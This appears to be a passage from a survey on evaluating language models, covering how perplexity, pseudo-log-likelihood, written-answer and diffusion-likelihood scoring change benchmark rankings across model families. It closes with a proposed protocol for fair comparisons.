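| 7B | 31.9% | 56.5% | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| 13B | 57.0% | 64.0% | 68.2% | 68.3% |
| 70B | 70.9% | 74.6% | 77.9% | 76.7% |

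Without examples, tuning raises the smallest model's score by 24.6 points. With five examples, it raises that model's score by 3.4 points, barely raises the 13B model's, and lowers the largest model's by 1.2. Five solved questions can't teach a model the facts needed for over a thousand others, so they mostly show it how to answer. Since they replace nearly all of tuning's benefit, tuning must also have largely taught the models how to answer, which supports the interface explanation for these models.

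Letter bias doesn't fully explain why larger models score higher. With five examples, the base model's accuracy still rises by 21.5 points from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Averaging over all the option orders removes most of the letter bias, but the gain is still 16.4 points. Larger models may know more, compare options better or both, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone. Comparing options can itself require common sense, since a model often needs it to reject a wrong answer.

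A flat curve for statement ranking also does not show that knowledge stays flat. The method has no prior correction, so a model can learn a fact and still rank it below a false statement in more ordinary words. Such errors would limit how much greater knowledge improves the score and could make the curve level off early.

The machine-written sentences seem to be a smaller problem. In a sample of about 900, two model judges found that 99% preserved the meaning of the question and option, and a judge found that the sentences for a given question had the same structure 95% of the time. These checks can't rule out small differences in style that affect perplexity, though, and such differences may be enough to change which sentence ranks first, because for most models the perplexities of the two best-ranked sentences were nearly equal on average.

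Bondielli and colleagues take those narrow margins as a sign that the models' preferences are diffuse. But the margins are narrow partly because perplexity averages over every token, which shrinks the effect of a difference in a single word, so they are a poor measure of how sure the model is. If two 20-token sentences differ only in the last word, and one word is seven times as probable as the other, their perplexities might be 7.4 and 8.2.

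The set of questions could also favor prompting. CommonsenseQA contributes 10,322 questions, but the validation set that evaluators usually use has only 1,221, so most of the 10,322 must come from the training set. Developers sometimes include such questions in instruction tuning, as they did for FLAN-T5. Training on the original multiple-choice questions could raise a model's prompted score without making the rewritten statements much more probable. The tuned models would then reach the crossover earlier partly because they had been trained on the test questions.

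Scoring the same statements with a prior correction would show how much of the flat curve comes from wording. Asking the models whether each statement is true, without listing the other options, would show how much a direct question helps on its own. Bondielli and colleagues leave both comparisons to future work.

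## Comparing model families under different scoring methods

When one language model outscores another, the reason may be that it has learned more or that the scoring method suits it better. Within a family such as Gopher, the models differ mostly in size. Models from different families usually also differ in training objective, training text, tokenizer and tuning, and many of them can't produce the same kinds of score:

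| Type of model | Score from probabilities | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open causal model (Llama) | Log probability of the answer | Yes |
| Closed commercial model (GPT-5) | Often none | Yes |
| Masked model (BERT) | Pseudo-log-likelihood | Not in practice |
| Replaced-token model (ELECTRA) | A rating of each token | No |
| Diffusion model (LLaDA) | An estimate from random masking | Yes |

### Why a masked model's score is not a probability

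Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, score a sentence of n tokens with a masked model by its pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL), hiding each token in turn:

PLL = log p(w₁ | all other tokens) + … + log p(wₙ | all other tokens)

A masked model that scores one token per pass needs 164 passes for a HellaSwag question with four endings of 41 tokens, while a causal model needs four. Salazar and colleagues also trained a copy of BERT to approximate the total score in one pass, which saves most of the computation.

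*Transparency at the Source* (2023) notes that a causal model's token probabilities multiply to the probability of the sentence, but a masked model's don't. Suppose a language has only two sentences, "Hong Kong" and "San Francisco", and both are equally common. A perfect causal model gives "Hong" a probability of 0.5 and then "Kong" a probability of 1, so the sentence gets 0.5. A perfect masked model gives each word a probability of 1 when the other word is visible, so the product is 1. "San Francisco" also gets 1, so the two scores add up to 2, but the probabilities of all the sentences in a language can't add up to more than 1.

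*On Masked Pre-training and the Marginal Likelihood* (2023) shows how to compute a sentence's log probability from a masked model's scores. The evaluator would have to hide one token, then two, and so on up to the whole sentence, average the log probabilities for each number of hidden tokens, and add up the averages. In the example, hiding one token contributes 0 and hiding both contributes log 0.5, which gives the correct total of −0.69. Pseudo-log-likelihood uses only the scores with one token hidden.

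A pseudo-perplexity of 5 for BERT and a perplexity of 12 for GPT-2 don't mean that BERT predicts text better, because the two measures are computed differently. Accuracies are still comparable in principle, since each model ranks the options by its own scores. But the two kinds of score can rank options differently for reasons unrelated to common sense. For example, a causal model has to predict "Hong" without access to "Kong", which lowers the score of an option containing the name, while a masked model predicts each word from the other and gives both a high probability.

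Salazar and colleagues used these scores to choose among candidate transcripts and translations. They avoided the problem of scale by combining each model's score with the original system's score, using a weight tuned for that model. BERT beat the GPT-2 model of similar size in all eight speech comparisons, but GPT-2 won five of the six comparisons on translation into English. Most of the gaps were small, and which family did better depended on the task even with the scale corrected. *An Application of Pseudo-Log-Likelihoods to Natural Language Scoring* (2022) points out that Salazar and colleagues tested no commonsense datasets.

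### Words that split into several tokens

A masked model can also score a rare word too highly because of how its tokenizer splits the word. BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". When the evaluator hides one piece at a time, the model can easily guess it from the other two, so the word gets a high score even where it is surprising.

Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, fix this by hiding each token together with any later tokens of the same word. When BERT predicts "so" in "souvenir", it can no longer see "uven" and "ir". They tested the change on simple sentences such as "The traveler lost the souvenir". Under the original rule, BERT tended to give higher scores to sentences with more tokens, while GPT-2 tended to give them lower scores, and the two models' scores correlated only weakly. Under the new rule, BERT also tended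 to score longer sentences lower, and the correlation was much stronger.

They also scored BLiMP, a test with 67,000 pairs of sentences in which the model should prefer the grammatical one. They compared three rules for what to hide:

| Hidden tokens | BERT large | RoBERTa large | RoBERTa's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scored token only | 84.8% | 86.5% | 1.7 |
| The scored token and later tokens of its word | 85.0% | 87.5% | 2.5 |
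| The whole word | 82.6% | 85.9% | 3.3 |

RoBERTa's lead over BERT nearly doubles from the first rule to the last, although both models have the same training objective and all three rules compute a "pseudo-log-likelihood". The choice of rule could have a larger effect on commonsense tests, where the options usually differ more than BLiMP's sentence pairs do. For example, BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into several tokens, so the original rule gives it an advantage over a common word that the tokenizer keeps whole.

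EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* and *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* both describe dividing by the number of bytes as a way to keep a causal model's score independent of its tokenizer. But this doesn't correct a masked model's score for "souvenir", because the sum is already too high before the division.

### Was the NRC comparison a fair test of families?

Peng and colleagues reported that NRC with ELECTRA beat perplexity with other models. To make the comparison fair, they chose versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and ELECTRA with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, and added the larger GPT-2 XL. They did not match the models' training data or computation. According to Salazar and colleagues, BERT was trained on 17 GB of text, GPT-2 on 40 GB and RoBERTa on 160 GB. *ELECTRA* reports about 33 billion tokens of text for its large model, ten times as many as for BERT. It also reports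 that training this model took about as much computation as training RoBERTa and about 16 times as much as training BERT, but gives no figure for GPT-2.

The published results give a rough estimate of how much these differences matter. The table shows the change in accuracy over the eight question-answering tests when the evaluator scores the question and answer together.

| Change of model | What differs | Average gain | Range |
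|---|---|---|---|
| BERT to RoBERTa | Training data, computation, tokenizer | +6.8 | +0.5 to +11.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium to GPT-2 XL | Size | +7.7 | +1.9 to +16.1 |
| RoBERTa to ELECTRA with NRC | Objective and score | +6.7 | +0.9 to +14.0 |

Better training, with the same objective and scoring method, raises accuracy by as much as switching to NRC does. ELECTRA's 15-point average lead over GPT-2 Medium, the causal model with the same width and depth, is therefore weak evidence about causal models in general. The comparison with RoBERTa is fairer because both models were trained with similar amounts of computation and on far more text than BERT. Some of ELECTRA's 6.7-point lead over RoBERTa probably comes from the discriminator or its score.

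These results cannot establish which of the two matters. RoBERTa does not produce replacement ratings, and ELECTRA's discriminator does not produce word probabilities, so changing the score means changing the model. A cleaner experiment would train a masked model and a replaced-token model of the same size on the same text, with the same amount of computation. That would remove the other differences in training, but the objective and score would still change together.

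### Five methods on four models

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether one scoring method works best for every model. They used questions about pragmatics, meaning how people understand language that isn't literal. Each question describes a situation and asks what a speaker meant, for example by an ironic remark. The test has 20 to 40 questions for each of seven phenomena, including humor, deceit and metaphor.

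The study compared five scoring methods: free answers marked by hand, likelihood ranking, label scoring, ratings on a five-point scale and similarity between vectors. Label scoring worked best for text-davinci-002, Llama 2 7B and FLAN-T5 XL. For GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, free answers were slightly more accurate than label scoring, and likelihood ranking was also more accurate. This model's free answers had the highest accuracy in the study, whereas Llama 2 did rather poorly with free answers. Using only free answers would therefore have made the gap between these two models look larger than using only label scoring.

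The best method also varied by phenomenon. For text-davinci-002, free answers, likelihood ranking and label scoring each came first on some phenomena. The choice of method seemed to matter more for the weaker models. A ceiling effect doesn't explain this pattern, because the strongest model was still far from perfect.

Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct does well with free answers because it was trained to give coherent replies, and that such training may also have made its log probabilities less reliable. This is plausible, but the four models also differ in size and training data. Two of the scoring methods differed between models too. For FLAN-T5, the researchers replaced the ordinary log probability with a pseudo-likelihood and hid whole words, because hiding single tokens had worked worse. For the two OpenAI models, the vectors used to score similarity came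 from a separate embedding model, so the score measured that model and was necessarily the same for both.

They recommend against ratings, which take more computation. Ratings showed no clear benefit even though the results include only the best of four rating scales for each model, which should have favored the method.

### Two models that trade places

Newer models can differ by much more. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) checked the evaluation programs of eight cybersecurity tests. One of these, RedSage-Bench, has 30,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly about facts, so it is not a commonsense test. The researchers scored eight open models both by the log probabilities they assigned to the answer choices and by the answers the models wrote.

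| Model | Log probability | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.6% | 45.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 8B | 84.2% | 85.3% |
| Primus-Nemotron 70B | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Foundation-Sec 8B | 74.4% | 78.2% |
| Primus-Merged 8B | 73.8% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 59.2% | 85.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26.7% | 25.5% |

Gemma 4 falls from first to seventh when the models are scored by written answer instead of log probability, while Qwen3.6 rises from seventh to a tie for first. The other six models' scores differ by at most 5.2 points between the two methods, so large reversals are the exception here.

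Berriche and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but they rule out replies being cut short. The benchmark's original program stopped each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 starts its replies with reasoning, so the program cut them off before the answer and scored the model 0%. The written scores in the table come from runs without that stop.

Gemma 4's low written score is probably due more to the prompt and the way its replies were read than to a lack of knowledge. The researchers also ran a standardized version of the test, which used each model's own chat format, allowed up to 2,048 tokens and used another language model to read the answers. Gemma 4 averaged 86.9% over the benchmark's five parts on this version, and Qwen3.6 averaged 87.3%. Because this version changed several settings at once, the results don't show which of them had lowered Gemma 4's score.

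Qwen3.6's log-probability score may be low because the model usually reasons before answering, so the evaluator would be scoring answers at a point where the model was about to write something else. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model got 80% by log probability and only 57% by written answer on a 100-question computer security test from MMLU. The solved examples in that test's prompt may have helped by showing that a letter should come next.

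The GPT-OSS results show that agreement between two methods is not enough reason to trust them. The model scored about the 25% expected from guessing under both methods, but averaged 84.7% in the standardized version.

The treatment of unreadable replies can have an even larger effect. On another test, where models match a software flaw to a standard category, the original scoring program could read only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 answers, both of them correct. It left out the other 998 and reported 100%, while counting them as wrong gives 0.2%.

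### Diffusion models on HellaSwag

A diffusion language model starts with all the tokens of its answer hidden and fills them in over several steps, using the words on both sides. It therefore has no left-to-right sequence of probabilities to add up. *Speculative Refinement* (Gupta, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the likelihood of each answer option for LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model. The method hides a random part of the option, scores the hidden tokens, repeats this eight times and averages the results.

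On HellaSwag, LLaDA scored 45.62% and Phi-2, a causal model with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 54.94%. On ARC-Challenge, LLaDA scored 51.45% and Phi-2 scored 58.10%. Phi-2 scored higher on both benchmarks despite being smaller, but the models differ in training data and tuning as well as objective. LLaDA's scores for the answer options are also partly random estimates, so two options with close scores could switch order between runs.

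Both HellaSwag scores look low for models of this size. Using the token average, Chizhov and colleagues measured 62% for Llama 3.2 with only 1 billion parameters. The scores are probably low because Gupta and colleagues did not divide by length. Dividing by length typically adds 15 to 20 points on HellaSwag, but the gain may differ between the two models, so normalized scores could show a larger or smaller gap.

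When the models write answers, their ranking depends on the test and on how many steps the diffusion model, LLaDA, takes. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, LLaDA scored 8.72% with 8 steps and 44.81% with 64, compared with 47.38% for Phi-2. On the harder MATH problems, LLaDA scored higher than Phi-2 at every setting, with 22.32% at 64 steps compared with 5.22%. Gupta and colleagues interpret the different rankings as a sign that likelihood and written answers measure different abilities. They may be right, but they didn't use both scoring methods on any one test, so the difference between the tests could also explain the result.

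Likelihood scoring can also leave part of a system untested. Gupta and colleagues built a hybrid in which Phi-2 writes a draft and LLaDA revises it. With 64 steps, the hybrid scored 54.28% on GSM8K, better than either model alone. On HellaSwag it scored 45.62%, the same as LLaDA alone, because likelihood scoring never uses the draft.

### Open and closed models in one table

Berriche and colleagues had to leave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of their comparison of the two methods because closed models often don't return log probabilities. Other researchers include closed models in their results but score them differently.

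Raimondi and colleagues scored open and closed models differently on CompMath-MCQ, their set of 1,500 university mathematics questions with three options each. For five open models, they ranked the options by length-normalized likelihood. They asked three closed models to write the number of the right option. One table reports all eight results as "normalized accuracy", although only the open models' results used normalization.

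| Model | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Written choice | 90.9% |
| GPT-5 | Written choice | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Likelihood | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | Likelihood | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Written choice | 86.5% |

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that a gap between open and closed models persists. The best closed model leads the best open one by 1.5 points, or about 22 questions, much less than a change of scoring method can produce. The difference in scoring could favor either group. The closed models could compare the options, which usually helps large tuned models, but the researchers marked any reply in the wrong format as an error, and the open models could not make format errors.

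The researchers could have asked the open models to write a choice too. Open models can take any test that a closed model can, so a table that includes both doesn't need to mix methods. Likelihood scores for the open models would still make sense in a separate column.

Mixed scoring also occurs on commonsense tests. When Liu and colleagues compared Vera with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on CommonsenseQA, they scored GPT-3.5 by probabilities and GPT-4 by written verdicts, which is why GPT-4 came out far below the older model. Another drawback of the OLMo 2 report's practice of keeping the better of two scores is that it gives every model two chances to benefit from luck.

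### A protocol for a fair comparison

An evaluator should first choose a scoring method that works for every model in the comparison. If the comparison includes closed models, all the models have to be scored on their written answers. If it includes BERT or ELECTRA, no method gives exactly the same kind of score for every model, so the results reflect both the model and the way it was scored. Tests with nearly identical options, such as PIQA and WinoGrande, are then the safest choice, because differences in length and word frequency mostly cancel out. Kauf and Ivanova also expect their corrected score to be most useful in such controlled comparisons.

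The evaluator should then add at least one more method wherever the models allow it, because the results of Bondielli and colleagues suggest that any single method tends to favor either small or large models. For open causal models, a good pair is likelihood ranking with the options left out of the prompt and prompted selection with the options included. To find the best method for each model, the evaluator should choose it on one set of questions and report accuracy on another.

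When the answer options differ in length, likelihood scores should use the sum of the token log-probabilities divided by the number of bytes in the option. Scoring masked models also requires the masking rule from Kauf and Ivanova.

Each scoring method needs its own answer-only baseline, especially on SWAG and HellaSwag, where some model families may be better than others at recognizing machine-written endings. If a model leads another by 5 points both with and without the question, the lead is not evidence that it understands the situations better.

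The results should include the lead under each method, not just an average. In the RedSage-Bench results, Llama 3.3 beats Primus-Merged by 11.0 points on log probability and by 6.1 on written answers, so the ranking holds under both methods and only the size of the lead is uncertain. Llama 3.3 leads RedSage-Qwen3 by 0.6 points on one method and trails by 0.2 on the other, so the two are best described as tied. Gemma 4 leads Qwen3.6 by 27.4 points on one method and trails by 40.2 on the other. Averaging the two would put Qwen3.6 ahead by 6.4 points and hide that something had gone wrong in both tests.

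Chance differences between questions add to this spread. Berriche and colleagues measure their effect by repeatedly sampling the questions with replacement and ranking the models on each sample. They use the same sample for every model so that an unusually easy one doesn't favor any of them. Doing this for each scoring method would show whether a model's lead is larger than sampling noise, and comparing the results would show whether the lead holds across methods.

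Finally, the evaluator should publish the exact prompts, token limits, stop rules and extraction rules, along with the share of replies that the program couldn't read. Berriche and colleagues checked nine such settings for each of their eight benchmarks and found that the documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings. Publishing the raw replies also helps, because other researchers can then apply a different extraction rule without running the models again.
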